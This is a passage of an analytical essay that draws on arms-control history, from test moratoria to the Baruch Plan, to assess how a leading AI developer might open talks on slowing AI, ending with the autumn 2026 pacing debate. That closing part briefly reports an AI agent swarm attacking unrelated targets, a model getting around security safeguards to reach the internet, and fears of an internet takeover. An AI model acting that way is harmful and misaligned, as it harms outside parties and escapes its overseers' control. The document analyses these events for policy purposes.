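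Gorbachev tried to answer the doubts about cheating. In December 1985 he offered to admit American inspectors if the United States joined the halt in testing, and Time reported that the administration suddenly began listening. The following summer, private American scientists installed seismic instruments near the main Soviet test site. But an American government analysis in FBIS Trends (1986) concluded that the August 1986 extension of the halt seemed designed mainly to appeal to Western critics of Reagan's policy.

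He also weakened his deadlines. In March 1986 he said the halt would last until the next American explosion (Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Extend A-Test Ban--as Long as U.S. Refrains*). The United States tested in April, and in May he extended the halt anyway. The Reagan administration could see that it would get Soviet restraint for some time without giving anything in return. This is the problem described earlier, in which a rival expects a pause to continue whether or not it accepts the offer.

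Gorbachev's persistence eventually had some effect. The historian Alan Collins, whom Bidgood and Revill cite, argues that it began to break down Western distrust of Soviet motives. The two governments held six meetings of testing experts between July 1986 and July 1987, measured each other's explosions in 1988 and ratified two older treaties limiting tests in 1990. Gorbachev announced another one-year moratorium in October 1991, and Congress then passed a temporary halt of its own, seven years after he had first stopped testing. The United States has not carried out a nuclear explosion since 1992.

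Reagan may also have been more interested than the official reply suggested. In January 1986, when Gorbachev proposed abolishing all nuclear weapons, Reagan wrote in his diary that "we'd be hard put to explain how we could turn it down" (National Security Archive). Soviet leaders had no access to the diary and had to judge US intentions by the nuclear tests in Nevada.

### Giving up weapons without a treaty

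Nixon renounced biological weapons on November 25, 1969. The American army had spent 25 years developing them. *Biological warfare*, in Issues in Science and Technology, lists anthrax, botulinum toxin and several other agents in the army's stocks. But Nixon's science advisers considered such weapons slow, unreliable and of little use on the battlefield. The United States could deter an attack with its nuclear arsenal, and it kept its chemical weapons.

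The United States tried to convince others that it had given up biological weapons. It destroyed its stocks, converted the facilities to other uses, published more about its research and invited the Soviet health minister to visit one of the converted sites. At first this seemed to work. In 1971 the Soviet Union stopped insisting that chemical and biological weapons be dealt with together, and in April 1972 the two countries signed the Biological Weapons Convention. Swedish ambassador Alva Myrdal had already called Nixon's decision the only true disarmament of the postwar period.

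The Biological Weapons Convention had no inspectors, and the Soviet Union secretly expanded its weapons program after signing. From the early 1970s, an apparently civilian organization called Biopreparat concealed much of the work. In 1979, anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet government blamed the deaths on contaminated meat. Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, acknowledged the program in 1992.

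*President Nixon's Decision to Renounce the U.S. Offensive Biological Weapons Program* (Tucker and Mahan, 2009) describes both countries as having advanced capabilities by the late 1960s, so Nixon's restraint did not cause the Soviet program. It also failed to change what the Soviet military did. Bidgood and Revill cite an interview in which the Russian scholar Sergei Rogov said that Soviet officers would not have believed American assurances whatever Washington did to prove them. The historian Raymond Garthoff later suggested that American intelligence agencies may have encouraged this disbelief by feeding Moscow false reports of secret weapons work while another part of the government was working hard to show that the United States was keeping its promise.

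The Soviet betrayal was dangerous, but Nixon's misjudgment of Moscow did not leave the United States defenseless, because American nuclear weapons still deterred an attack.

Bush's initiative of September 27, 1991 was much larger. The United States then had nearly 5,000 tactical nuclear weapons, shorter-range weapons for use on or near a battlefield, overseas. Bush promised to bring home and destroy all those launched from the ground, and to remove tactical weapons from ships and attack submarines. Gorbachev replied eight days later with similar promises, and Yeltsin extended them in January 1992. Neither country was bound to keep its promises, and neither could inspect the other.

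The Arms Control Association's *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives (PNIs) on Tactical Nuclear Weapons at a Glance* (2017) reports that the United States destroyed about 2,000 nuclear artillery shells and short-range missiles and had fewer than 1,000 tactical weapons left by the mid-1990s. Estimates of the original Soviet stock range from 12,000 to nearly 21,700, a difference about twice the size of the American force overseas.

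Russia has published little about what it destroyed. In 2005 the State Department complained that Russia had not reported on its artillery munitions, mines and several other types of warhead. Two years later a Russian general said that the army had committed to giving up all its tactical nuclear weapons, and that cuts elsewhere ranged from 30 percent on submarines to 60 percent in missile defense. In its 2022 compliance report, the United States found that Russia was meeting its commitments, according to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Cites Arms Control Compliance Concerns*. Russia probably removed thousands of weapons, but outsiders can't say how many.

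The quick reply owed much to a fear that both governments already shared. In August 1991, Soviet officials had detained Gorbachev and tried to seize power, and Bush worried about who controlled the Soviet arsenal. Sokov and Potter, in *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives 1991-92*, describe control over tactical weapons in Central Asia and the Caucasus as a top Soviet concern. A Soviet official calculated that Gorbachev's measures would also save about 11 billion roubles at a time when the economy was collapsing.

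Bush was ready to make his cuts even if the Soviet Union did not reciprocate, and strategists outside the government had questioned the need for tactical nuclear weapons since 1989 (Los Angeles Times' *Global Nuclear Threat Eased, Hardly Ended*). By the autumn of 1991, each government probably preferred to withdraw most of these weapons whatever the other did. The case is therefore weak evidence that restraint can persuade a reluctant rival to follow.

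Going first still made a difference. Many senior Soviet officials doubted that the American offer was genuine and had to be persuaded to reciprocate, which would have been much harder without an offer. Bush had an American diplomat brief Gorbachev and then telephoned him before speaking on television. The two governments had also spent nine years negotiating their previous agreement, on long-range weapons, and might not have had time to negotiate this one before the Soviet Union ceased to exist in December.

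### What the successes had in common

| Case | Could the first mover spare what it gave up? | Could the rival check? | Reply | What else may explain it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain cuts battleships, 1906–07 | Yes, at first | Yes | Refusal after 9 months | Germany had a chance to catch up |
| Soviet test halt, 1958 | Yes, for some months | Partly | Joint halt after 7 months, which Moscow ended in 1961 | Public pressure, then the Berlin crisis |
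| Kennedy halts atmospheric tests, 1963 | Yes | Yes | Treaty in 6 weeks | Cuba, fallout, the quarrel with China, talks already planned |
| Nixon renounces biological weapons, 1969 | Yes | Partly | Treaty after 29 months, then secret cheating | Both governments cared more about nuclear talks |
| Gorbachev halts tests, 1985 | At first, but less as it continued | Mostly | No matching halt in 19 months, some progress later | America was building new weapons |
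| Bush withdraws tactical weapons, 1991 | Yes | Very little | Similar cuts in 8 days | Fear of losing control, shortage of money |

The table gives little support to the idea that sacrifice persuades a rival. Every first mover, including Kennedy and Bush, began with something it could spare. Gorbachev's 19-month halt was probably the most demanding of the six first moves, so in theory it should have been the most convincing. It did improve opinions of him over several years, but it got a worse immediate response than Kennedy's pledge, even though Kennedy gave up almost nothing.

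Verification does not distinguish the successes from the failures either. Germany could count the battleships Britain was building and still refused to reciprocate, while Bush and Gorbachev exchanged promises that neither could check. Inspections might have exposed the Soviet biological program, so they matter for whether restraint lasts, but they seem to matter less for whether the rival reciprocates at all.

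In both 1963 and 1991, the rival already had its own reasons to want the same restraint. Khrushchev had asked for an end to testing, and Soviet officials in 1991 were afraid of losing control of warheads. Each time, a recent scare had made the danger vivid, and the leaders had been writing to each other or talking privately.

Timing also helped. The United States and the Soviet Union had finished their atmospheric tests by 1963 and most of their weapons programs by 1991, so restraint did not interrupt anything important. By contrast, Germany in 1907 and the United States in 1985 were in the middle of arms buildups. Bidgood and Revill draw a similar lesson from their three cases, recommending action when both sides have reached a similar stage of modernization.

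Finally, Kennedy and Bush could both have survived being cheated. A few secret atmospheric tests or a few thousand hidden artillery shells would not have stopped the United States from retaliating with its long-range missiles. This protection explains why a cautious government was willing to go first, but not why a rival responds, since Nixon had it too.

### How much six cases can show

These cases are among the best known and are not a random sample. Historians write about gestures that led to a treaty, a famous refusal or a scandal. When a government quietly decided against building something and its rival never noticed, historians have much less to study. Five of the six cases also involve the same two countries during the same rivalry, and each country learned from earlier attempts, so the cases are not independent.

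Even if they were, two successes in six would be consistent with an underlying success rate anywhere from about 4 to 78 percent (95 percent confidence interval). The number of successes also depends on when they are counted. Nixon's decision looked like one of the great successes of arms control in 1975, and Gorbachev's moratorium looked like a complete failure in 1987, but by the end of 1992 most people would have revised both judgments.

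More recent attempts have done no better with the main rivals. After the United States announced in 2019 that it was leaving the treaty on intermediate-range missiles, Russia said it would not deploy such missiles in any region until American ones appeared there. NATO governments, which accused Russia of having already broken the treaty, showed little interest, and Russia ended the moratorium in August 2025. In 2022 the United States promised not to destroy satellites in tests of ground-launched missiles. Many countries supported the idea at the United Nations, but Russia and China reacted negatively. India and Pakistan are a more hopeful example. Each announced a halt to nuclear tests after 1998, and both have kept it through several crises.

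### Restraining speed instead of weapons

Bush gave up a fixed number of weapons, so the United States would have lost no more if Gorbachev had taken two years to reply instead of eight days. But a leader in AI that slows down loses more of its lead every month it waits for an answer. At half its rival's pace, it would lose four days if the answer came as fast as in 1991, and about three weeks if it took as long as the 1963 treaty. If it waited 19 months, as Gorbachev once did, it would lose nine and a half months, and a leader that started six months ahead would end up three and a half months behind.

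Gorbachev's pause in nuclear testing eventually influenced American opinion, but it would be dangerous for an AI developer to rely on the same effect. He could continue the pause because the Soviet Union already had more than enough nuclear weapons to deter an attack, and another year of American tests would not change that. No amount of AI would let a country stop worrying about falling behind, at least if a rival's large lead in AI might overcome its other defenses.

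The timing condition doesn't hold well either. China is trying to catch up, as Germany was in 1907, so an American request for an equal slowdown resembles the British one. A Chinese newspaper in 2026 could describe the American request much as Lee warned foreigners would see the British one. A common ceiling would come closer to the conditions of 1963 and 1991, because both countries would end up at a similar stage.

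China would also need its own reasons to slow down. Fear of losing control of its models would be the closest parallel to Soviet fears about warheads in the Caucasus, but neither government has yet had an AI scare comparable to the Cuban crisis or the August coup. The leading side can prepare an offer in advance and make it soon after a serious accident, when both governments may be more willing to listen.

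The personal side is easier to influence. Washington could explain a pause to Beijing privately before announcing it, as Bush did with Gorbachev. Tong Zhao, a specialist on Chinese nuclear policy who contributed to Bidgood and Revill's study, argues that Moscow and Beijing are more likely to oppose a sensible measure if it comes from Washington. He suggests letting other countries, particularly in the Global South, propose it. That would suit an international AI standard better than a single country's pause, which only that country can announce.

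Protection against cheating may be the condition that changes most as AI improves. Today a secret Chinese training run would not prevent American nuclear retaliation, so Washington could take a limited risk, much as Nixon did when he renounced biological weapons. If AI were close to a breakthrough that could disable the American nuclear arsenal, one hidden project might matter more than the whole Soviet biological program did. The historical cases are therefore most relevant to restraint that begins well before that point.

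The nuclear testing moratorium of 1958 to 1961 is probably the most useful precedent for a pause in AI training. It was the only one of the six cases in which both superpowers stopped their main experiments for years, and they did so without a treaty or inspectors. But laboratories on both sides kept designing weapons, and the Soviet Union was able to resume with a long series of tests. Unless the limits also covered preparatory research, an AI developer could likewise use a pause to prepare a much larger training run, which would be harder to detect than a nuclear test.

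Governments could reach an agreement on AI faster by accepting one that achieves less, as Kennedy and Khrushchev did with the 1963 test ban treaty. It banned the nuclear tests that other countries could easily detect but allowed underground ones. Governments could similarly ban only the largest training runs, which need enormous data centers and a great deal of electricity, and leave smaller ones unregulated. China might accept such a limit relatively quickly. But nuclear designers kept improving their weapons through underground tests, and AI researchers might keep improving their models through smaller runs.

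## Past arms races that began with threats or simultaneous offers

A government that wants to slow an arms race without restraining itself first can offer to hold back only if its rivals do the same, threaten to race harder unless they stop, or refuse to give anything up until inspectors are at work. Governments tried all three in the twentieth century, with one clear success, one disputed success and two failures.

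### Sacrifices offered on condition

Winston Churchill, then the minister in charge of the British navy, proposed a "naval holiday" in March 1912, five years after Germany had refused to discuss limits on battleships. He told Parliament that he expected Germany to start three large ships in 1913 and Britain to start five in response. If Germany started none, he said, Britain would start none either. Unlike the British cut of 1906, this offer would not require Britain to give up any ships if Germany refused.

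The Kaiser replied that such arrangements were possible only between allies. Churchill repeated the proposal in March 1913, and the Auckland Star's *Holiday Proposal* (1913) reported that some Berlin newspapers thought he wanted to let British shipyards catch up with their backlog while German yards, which were short of work, closed. When he tried again later that year, the idea drew little response in Berlin apart from indignation, according to Papers Past's *A Naval Holiday*.

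Germans also had reason to wonder whether Churchill spoke for his government. The International Churchill Society (2015) describes opposition from the press, the Conservatives and some of his own colleagues. It quotes the historian A. J. P. Taylor's view that "probably only Churchill took it seriously". The German ambassador, however, assured Berlin that Churchill meant it. In a May 1913 memorandum, Foreign Secretary Grey (1913) gave reasons against letting Churchill meet Admiral Tirpitz, the head of the German navy.

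The terms were probably a bigger obstacle. Churchill intended Britain to keep 16 large ships for every 10 German ones, and a naval holiday would have preserved that advantage. If Germany refused, it faced nothing worse than the race it was already in.

At the Washington Naval Conference in November 1921, the American secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, made the same kind of offer and had a treaty within three months. He proposed that the United States, Britain and Japan build no new capital ships (battleships and battle cruisers) for at least ten years. Harding and Hughes (1921), in *Conference on the Limitation of Armament*, also listed what each country would give up:

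| | Newer ships | Older ships | Tons given up | Ships left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 15 | 15 | 845,740 | 18 |
| Britain | 4 | 19 | 583,375 | 22 |
| Japan | 7, plus 8 planned | 10 | 448,928 | 10 |

The United States had spent more than $330 million on its 15 new ships, and some were over 80 percent complete. Under Hughes's plan, it would account for 45 percent of the total tonnage scrapped. But Hughes said that no country should have to "make these sacrifices alone", and he would scrap the American ships only if the other countries accepted the plan.

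Hughes had also made sure he could carry out his plan. Dickinson College's *Washington Naval Conference* (2020) describes how he kept it secret until the opening session and kept the admirals on his side without letting them take control. He also involved Senator Henry Cabot Lodge, who had helped defeat President Wilson's peace treaty in the Senate. Three days after the speech, the British delegate Arthur Balfour accepted the plan "in spirit and in principle", as The Spectator (1921) reported.

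Japan took longer to agree because its navy wanted 70 percent of American strength and Hughes was offering 60. American codebreakers were reading Tokyo's instructions to its delegates, so he knew that Japan would settle for 60. Japan also insisted on keeping the battleship *Mutsu*, which, according to Papers Past, Japanese newspapers said was already in service. Hughes agreed, and in return the United States finished two more battleships and Britain built two new ones. The three countries also agreed not to build new fortifications on many of their Pacific islands, which made Japan safer from attack. The treaty of February 6, 1922 limited Britain and the United States to 525,000 tons of capital ships each and Japan to 315,000, a ratio of 5:5:3.

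Hughes and Churchill used almost the same form of offer, so the form can't explain why only Hughes succeeded. Failing to reach an agreement would have been much worse for Hughes's rivals than for Churchill's. The United States was building faster than Britain or Japan could afford to, and Japan was already spending about a third of its national budget on its navy. Hughes may also have given up less than he appeared to. Congress was reluctant to pay for all the ships, and the British admiral Sir Percy Scott called building battleships "an insane policy" when asked about the American proposals (Papers Past).

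The limits on capital ships lasted almost fifteen years. Hughes had also proposed caps on cruisers, destroyers and submarines, but the conference failed to agree on them, so the navies competed in large cruisers until another treaty limited those in 1930. Many Japanese officers resented the ratio, and in December 1934 Japan gave notice that it would leave the treaty. After the limits expired at the end of 1936, it began building a battleship almost twice the permitted size. Japan had accepted second-class status while it was short of money, and rejected that status once it had other priorities. An AI agreement that fixes the leader's advantage could fail in the same way if a follower's priorities change.

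A conditional offer can be evidence of sincerity even before anyone has given anything up, because the rival might accept it. Suppose an exploitative government would gain 3 in public sympathy from making an offer and lose 10 if it had to carry it out. It will bluff only if it thinks the chance of acceptance is below 3/10. An offer is therefore good evidence of sincerity if the rival could easily accept it, and very weak evidence if the rival is almost certain to reject it. Hughes's offer was better evidence than Churchill's, because Hughes named the ships and Britain could accept within three days, while Churchill could be fairly sure that Berlin would refuse.

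### New missiles and an offer of talks

In December 1979 NATO combined a threat with an offer. The Soviet Union was deploying the SS-20, a mobile missile with three warheads that could reach all of Western Europe. NATO (1979) announced that it would station 108 Pershing II missiles and 464 cruise missiles in Europe, and supported an American proposal for talks on limiting such weapons on both sides. NATO's deployment would begin in 1983 unless the Soviet Union had stopped deploying SS-20s by then, according to German History in Documents and Images' *NATO's Dual-Track Decision* (1979).

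NATO had no land-based missiles of this range in Europe, so it had nothing similar to trade. Its ministers argued that committing to deploy some would provide a foundation for serious negotiations. They also decided to withdraw 1,000 American nuclear warheads from Europe whatever Moscow did. This was a small act of restraint, although the new missiles threatened the Soviet Union far more than most of the withdrawn warheads did.

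For several years the plan appeared to have failed. The talks began in November 1981, shortly after President Reagan offered to cancel the deployment if Moscow scrapped all its missiles of this type. Many observers thought he had designed the offer to be refused. The number of SS-20s kept growing, and huge protests in Western Europe gave Soviet leaders a reason to wait and see whether NATO would back down. In November 1983 the West German parliament approved the deployment and the Soviet Union broke off the talks, as Internet-in-a-Box's *NATO Double-Track Decision* recounts. That month, some Soviet officials may have feared that a NATO exercise called Able Archer was cover for a nuclear attack.

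In December 1987 Reagan and Gorbachev signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which went further than Reagan's 1981 offer. It required both countries to destroy all their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometers. By 1991 the United States had destroyed 846 missiles and the Soviet Union 1,846.

People who believe in "peace through strength" credit the deployment. The Pershing IIs could hit targets in the western Soviet Union within about ten minutes, and Gorbachev later wrote that the treaty had removed a pistol held to his country's head. Others credit Gorbachev's change of policy. History News Network argues that the world nuclear disarmament movement deeply influenced him, and quotes his acknowledgment that his "new thinking" drew on the demands of scientists, physicians and antiwar groups. Brooks and Wohlforth, in *Power, Globalization, and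 the End of the Cold War*, argue that changes in global production did more than ideas to shift Soviet foreign policy in the 1980s. A review in The New Republic accepts that Reagan played a significant part in ending the Cold War but disputes the lessons his admirers draw from it.

The deployment alone was clearly not enough. Gorbachev's two predecessors faced the same missiles and never offered anything close to the final terms. But without the deployment, Washington would have had no missiles of its own to scrap. Gorbachev might have removed the SS-20s anyway, since he announced large cuts in Soviet forces in Eastern Europe a year later without asking for anything in return. Most likely, the missiles gave Washington something to trade, and Gorbachev was the first Soviet leader willing to make the trade. The agreement came eight years after NATO's decision, far longer than any lead in AI.

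### Inspection before disarmament

In 1946 the United States was the only country with atomic bombs, but it didn't expect that to last. Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who had directed much of the country's wartime science, had thought America and Britain would stay ahead for three or four years at most, according to *The Manhattan Project*, a history of the program. They believed only an international agreement could provide security after that.

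The financier Bernard Baruch presented the American proposal to the United Nations on June 14. In *The Baruch Plan* (1946) he called for an international authority that would own or manage all potentially dangerous atomic activities, starting with uranium, and inspect and license the rest. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its existing ones only after the system was working and penalties for violations were in place. No country could use its Security Council veto to protect a violator. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory, an earlier American report, shaped mainly by the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, had relied on openness and cooperation instead of immediate punishment.

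Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order. According to a telegram from the American ambassador, Smith (1946), Gromyko wanted an agreement to ban atomic weapons and destroy existing stocks first, and to leave inspection for later.

The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* uses Soviet documents to follow what happened next. In October, Foreign Minister Molotov condemned Baruch's plan as a device for keeping the American monopoly. A scientist in the Soviet delegation had warned that Moscow appeared to oppose any verification, and in November Stalin agreed to add permanent international inspection to the Soviet proposal. But inspection would operate within the Security Council system, where Moscow had a veto. In December the UN commission approved a report containing Baruch's proposals by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland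 abstaining. The Soviet veto in the Security Council kept it from going further.

Each government wanted the other to take the dangerous step first. Under Gromyko's plan, the Americans would have destroyed their bombs without knowing whether the Soviets were building any. Under Baruch's, the Soviets would have opened their country to inspectors and handed over their atomic industry while the Americans still had bombs. Baruch promised that American concessions would come in stages, but he gave no dates. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949. If it had stopped work for two years while the authority was getting started, and the Americans had then walked out, it would have had no bomb until about August 1951, while the United States would have had bombs the whole time.

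A better order might not have changed the result. Stalin had begun a crash program to build a bomb in August 1945, and forty years later Gromyko was certain that Stalin would never have given it up. The Americans gave the Soviets more reason for suspicion by testing two bombs in the Pacific in July 1946, while the UN commission was still discussing the American proposal. GovAI's *International Control of Powerful Technology* concludes from this period that radical schemes for controlling a dangerous technology can win broad support, but that this support can be tenuous and cynical. A government can safely endorse such a scheme if it expects its rival to refuse.

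### What a step up the ladder is supposed to mean

A threat works only if the rival understands it. The American nuclear strategist Herman Kahn tried to describe how threats might convey meaning in his 1965 book *On Escalation*. He imagined a conflict as a ladder with 44 rungs, each more intense than the one below. Davis and Stan (1984), in *Concepts and Models of Escalation*, a study for the RAND research organization, reproduce the whole ladder, which Kahn divided into seven groups:

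| Rungs | Kahn's name for the group | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | Subcrisis maneuvering | Solemn and formal declarations |
| 4–9 | Traditional crises | Show of force |
| 10–20 | Intense crises | Large conventional war |
| 21–25 | Bizarre crises | Local nuclear war |
| 26–31 | Exemplary central attacks | A demonstration attack on the enemy's homeland |
| 32–38 | Military central wars | An attack on the enemy's nuclear forces |
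| 39–44 | Civilian central wars | "Spasm" war, with no control at all |

Kahn saw escalation as a "competition in risk-taking", in a passage that the Hudson Institute quotes. Either side could usually win by increasing its effort if the other didn't match it. Escalating therefore showed how much danger a government would accept to get its way. For example, a modest mobilization added some strength and signaled that more would follow if necessary, according to the summary of Kahn in Baloogan Campaign Wiki's *Kahn's Escalation Ladder*. Stopping below a clear threshold, such as the first use of nuclear weapons, showed that a government still wanted to keep the conflict limited.

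De-escalating could invite the rival to do the same, but Kahn thought a suitable response was harder to force because an agreement, unlike a quarrel, usually takes two sides. He also noted that de-escalation isn't always friendly. After defeating France in 1940, Hitler avoided provoking the British because he hoped they would lose the will to fight. Kahn was also wary of looking too eager for peace. In a passage quoted by The New York Review of Books, he wrote that a side desperate to settle without any risk will probably get "a very bad bargain". This is an argument against starting with restraint, at least when the rival mistakes it for desperation.

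The main problem is that the rival may not be using the same escalation ladder. Morgan, in *Dancing with the Bear*, points out that Kahn's ladder metaphor assumes distinct steps that both sides can observe, a shared idea of where each side stands, and enough control over one's forces to move at will. In Korea and Vietnam, the opponents often couldn't tell whether a lull or a flare-up was deliberate. Davis and Stan quote Kahn's admission that the behavior he attributed to the Soviets might suit only American analysts. They describe Soviet military doctrine as favoring decisive action over the gradual signals Western planners envisioned. A limited strike that Washington intended as a warning might have looked to Moscow like the start of a general war.

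Rivals may have their own escalation ladders. War on the Rocks' *Escalation Management and Nuclear Employment in Russian Military Strategy* describes a Russian approach that applies force progressively in "dosed" amounts. Governments with different ladders can misread each other, and in AI they hardly agree on which measures are more serious. American officials might see a tighter chip control as ordinary trade policy, while Chinese officials see it as an attack on their country's future. Neither side can be sure whether cutting off cloud accounts is milder than restricting mineral exports. A government that plans to use such measures should tell the other side privately how serious it considers each one, and ask how the other side ranks them.

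### Choosing an order

The four orders expose the side that opens to different dangers:

| Order | What the opening side risks | What the rival learns | Bargaining power left | How failure looks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restraint first | Part of its lead | A good deal, if the restraint is hard to fake | An extension, and whatever it hasn't yet given up | The rival takes advantage of the pause |
| Conditional offer | Very little, unless the rival accepts | The exact terms, and some sincerity if acceptance is likely | Nearly all of it | Each side calls the other's offer propaganda |
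| Threat with an offer | Retaliation, and opposition at home | Resolve, but little about good intentions | A threat it can trade away, if it is able to carry it out | It carries out the threat and the talks stop |
| Control first | Little before the rival agrees, then secrecy | That it wants inspection, perhaps as a way to stay ahead | Its whole lead | The rival refuses and builds in secret |

Restraining first is the only opening that shows the rival a sacrifice before it has to decide anything. That makes it the strongest opening toward a rival that would like a deal but suspects a trick. But the leader needs a large enough lead to wait for a reply. If China took five months to reply, the United States would have to start at least five and a half months ahead to work at half pace and still have a three-month lead.

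A leader with a shorter lead should usually begin with a conditional offer, since it loses no time if the rival refuses. Like Hughes, it should name exactly what it would give up, choose things the rival can check, and win over the legislators and officials who could block the deal. The United States could, for example, list the training runs it would cancel on the day China accepted a matching limit. A conditional offer is weaker when the rival expects to do well without a deal, as Germany did in 1912. It also fails if the terms seem to preserve the leader's advantage, as they would if the United States and China slowed down equally.

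A threat joined to an offer makes most sense for a side that is behind in some respect and has nothing to trade. NATO was in that position with medium-range missiles in 1979. If the United States sped up its AI research to gain something to bargain with, it would add to a lead that China already fears. The proposal to restrict China's chip supply avoids this problem, but still requires a suspicious rival to believe that the pressure will end. Any threat also needs time to work, which a side with a short lead may not have.

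The case for establishing control first is strongest when a single hidden violation could decide the contest. Stopping without inspectors might then be more dangerous than continuing to race. But the follower has to expose its secret work while the leader is still ahead, so it needs more reassurance than Baruch gave the Soviets. The leader could open its own facilities first and set dates for its later concessions. It should also start before the follower has decided, as Stalin had by 1946, that it must have the technology whatever it is offered.

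The hardest position is a short lead over a rival that doubts the leader's motives. A long pause would give up too much of the lead, and a conditional offer alone might look like another attempt to stay ahead. The leader could instead make a small sacrifice immediately and a much larger offer at the same time. One month at half pace would use up about two weeks of the lead. Admitting Chinese inspectors to an American data center would use up none, although it would reveal some secrets. Kennedy's 1963 pledge on atmospheric nuclear tests similarly gave up little in advance and came with talks on a treaty that would bind both sides.

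## The attempt of autumn 2026, judged step by step

Amodei called for pacing on September 12, 2026, because of two developments that summer. AI was speeding up its own development, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had launched cyberattacks on targets unrelated to their task. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet. He thought a pause would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much about how they might go wrong.

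Anthropic's only new commitment at first was to host embedded evaluators. By Osgood's rules this was a good opening move, because the company announced it in advance and by late November, Amodei wrote, the evaluators had begun work. But Anthropic could keep this promise without delaying any model. It also called on governments to require the same of its competitors, which is closer to a demand than to the open invitation Osgood recommended.

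The essay's larger offer was to other American companies. Amodei wrote that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI". An American competitor could take this to mean that nobody would lose their place, but for Beijing it meant that China would stay second.

### Competitors agree within nine hours

The essay appeared at 10 a.m. on a Saturday. An hour later Elon Musk, the head of xAI, wrote that "Dario is right" (Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*). Musk had stayed out of earlier calls for a slowdown. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed at 12:30 p.m. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind followed at 7 p.m., adding that the details needed working through.

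Posts like these required almost no sacrifice, so an executive with no intention of slowing down could have written them too. Altman also said that OpenAI would not sell shares to the public in 2026, because it had too much safety work to do and could do it better as a private company. That may have been a real sacrifice if the company was otherwise ready to go public, but it did not slow any research.

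The executives also had political reasons to sound cautious. Midterm elections were 51 days away, legislators were pressing for action on AI, and Senator Bernie Sanders wanted to outlaw the most advanced systems. Berkowitz suggests that publicly putting safety first may have been the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown designed by others. David Sacks, a former Trump official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to pace frontier development without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, the effort was "just another bid for regulatory capture" or an election-season stunt.

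Sacks was hostile to the idea, but he proposed a fair test. The theory of costly signals implies the same test, because a company that only wanted favorable rules would talk about slowing down without doing it.

OpenAI did slow down in September, though apparently not in response to Anthropic. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, reports that OpenAI delayed training its most powerful models after an internal model got around security safeguards and gained unauthorized access to the internet. A company unfamiliar with the idea of pacing might have done the same. But OpenAI's reason was public and easy to understand, which makes the delay more believable than one with no stated cause.

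Agreeing on a common limit proved much harder. The Information's *OpenAI's 'Pacing 2.0' Problem* reported that Altman took his employees through three pacing proposals the industry had discussed, and predicted that OpenAI would find out how hard it is to get every frontier developer to agree. The four companies endorsed pacing on September 12 without having settled what it meant.

Even so, Hornstein found in *Anthropic, OpenAI 'Pacing' Spooks Some Startup Customers* that the September pledges alone had unsettled some of the companies' startup customers. A startup that builds its product on Anthropic's models has reason to worry if the next model may arrive late.

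### Washington and Beijing reply

President Trump responded the next day by playing down calls for his administration to slow AI, saying that the United States was leading China and that "whoever wins AI, wins", as Castillo and Chan (2026) report in *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development*. Two days later House Speaker Mike Johnson said that the country would lose its edge over China under a moratorium and that AI companies could regulate themselves. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent thought companies should answer for what they create, but he also stressed staying ahead of China.

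Johnson argued against a moratorium, which Amodei also rejects. But the main American objection applies to slower progress too, because the United States would lose some of its lead if its companies slowed down and China kept its pace.

The day after the essay appeared, an editorial in China's state-run Global Times called it a "Cold War playbook" that was "packed with containment provisions". On September 14, foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun warned that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would disrupt global AI governance. But he also said that all parties should work together on AI.

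The essay came out at a bad time for relations between the United States and China. Days earlier, three American security agencies had accused Chinese developers of "aggressive, malicious" efforts to copy American models, including Anthropic's. China's commerce ministry called the accusation groundless and said the United States wanted a monopoly. The foreign ministry was also disputing an Anthropic report about alleged activities linked to China. Beijing therefore already had a complaint to raise and a particular reason to distrust Anthropic.

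### How much the chip demand mattered

Amodei's request for tighter chip controls did not affect what he was asking of American competitors, because OpenAI and Google can pace their research whatever the United States sells to China. Beijing could not separate the two requests, because he offered no relief from the controls in return for Chinese restraint. He still paired them in November. According to Mowshowitz, Amodei's second essay backs three bills as ways to restrain China: MATCH, AI Overwatch and Chip Security.

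Amodei thinks the controls protect the lead that gives democracies room to slow down. He told CBS News that his "toughest dilemma" was that China might refuse to slow down.

He also had to persuade Washington, where Trump, Johnson and Bessent all raised competition with China. A plan that said nothing about chips would have looked even more like a concession to Beijing. The demand also predated this campaign. Anthropic had already argued that America's main task was "to avoid squandering our advantage". But Chinese officials read the essay too, and Beijing quoted back the part meant to reassure Washington.

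The demand clearly affected the tone of China's reply. The Global Times editorial attacked the "containment provisions", and the commentator Xiang Ligang objected to combining cooperation with chip limits. Lizzi Lee, of the Asia Society Policy Institute, asked, if the United States wants China's help with safety while restricting its computing power, "what exactly does that cooperation look like?"

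Dropping the demand would not have satisfied every Chinese critic. According to Stan, Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University pointed out that Anthropic competes with Chinese open-source models. That competition would be a reason for suspicion even if Amodei had never mentioned chips. The telecom analyst Ma Jihua told Qi that American companies had become nervous as Chinese models improved. "No company will actually slow down", Ma said. "They all want others to slow down while they keep running."

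Ma's explanation depends on China catching up. Qi supports it with the 2026 Stanford AI Index, which puts the overall performance gap between the best American and Chinese models at 2.7 percent. A commenter on the forum LessWrong instead suspected that Chinese companies were falling behind and that American ones could therefore slow down without losing their lead. Both are plausible reasons for a selfish company to favor pacing, so whether the American lead was shrinking or growing, Amodei could have avoided suspicion only by making a sacrifice that a selfish company would refuse.

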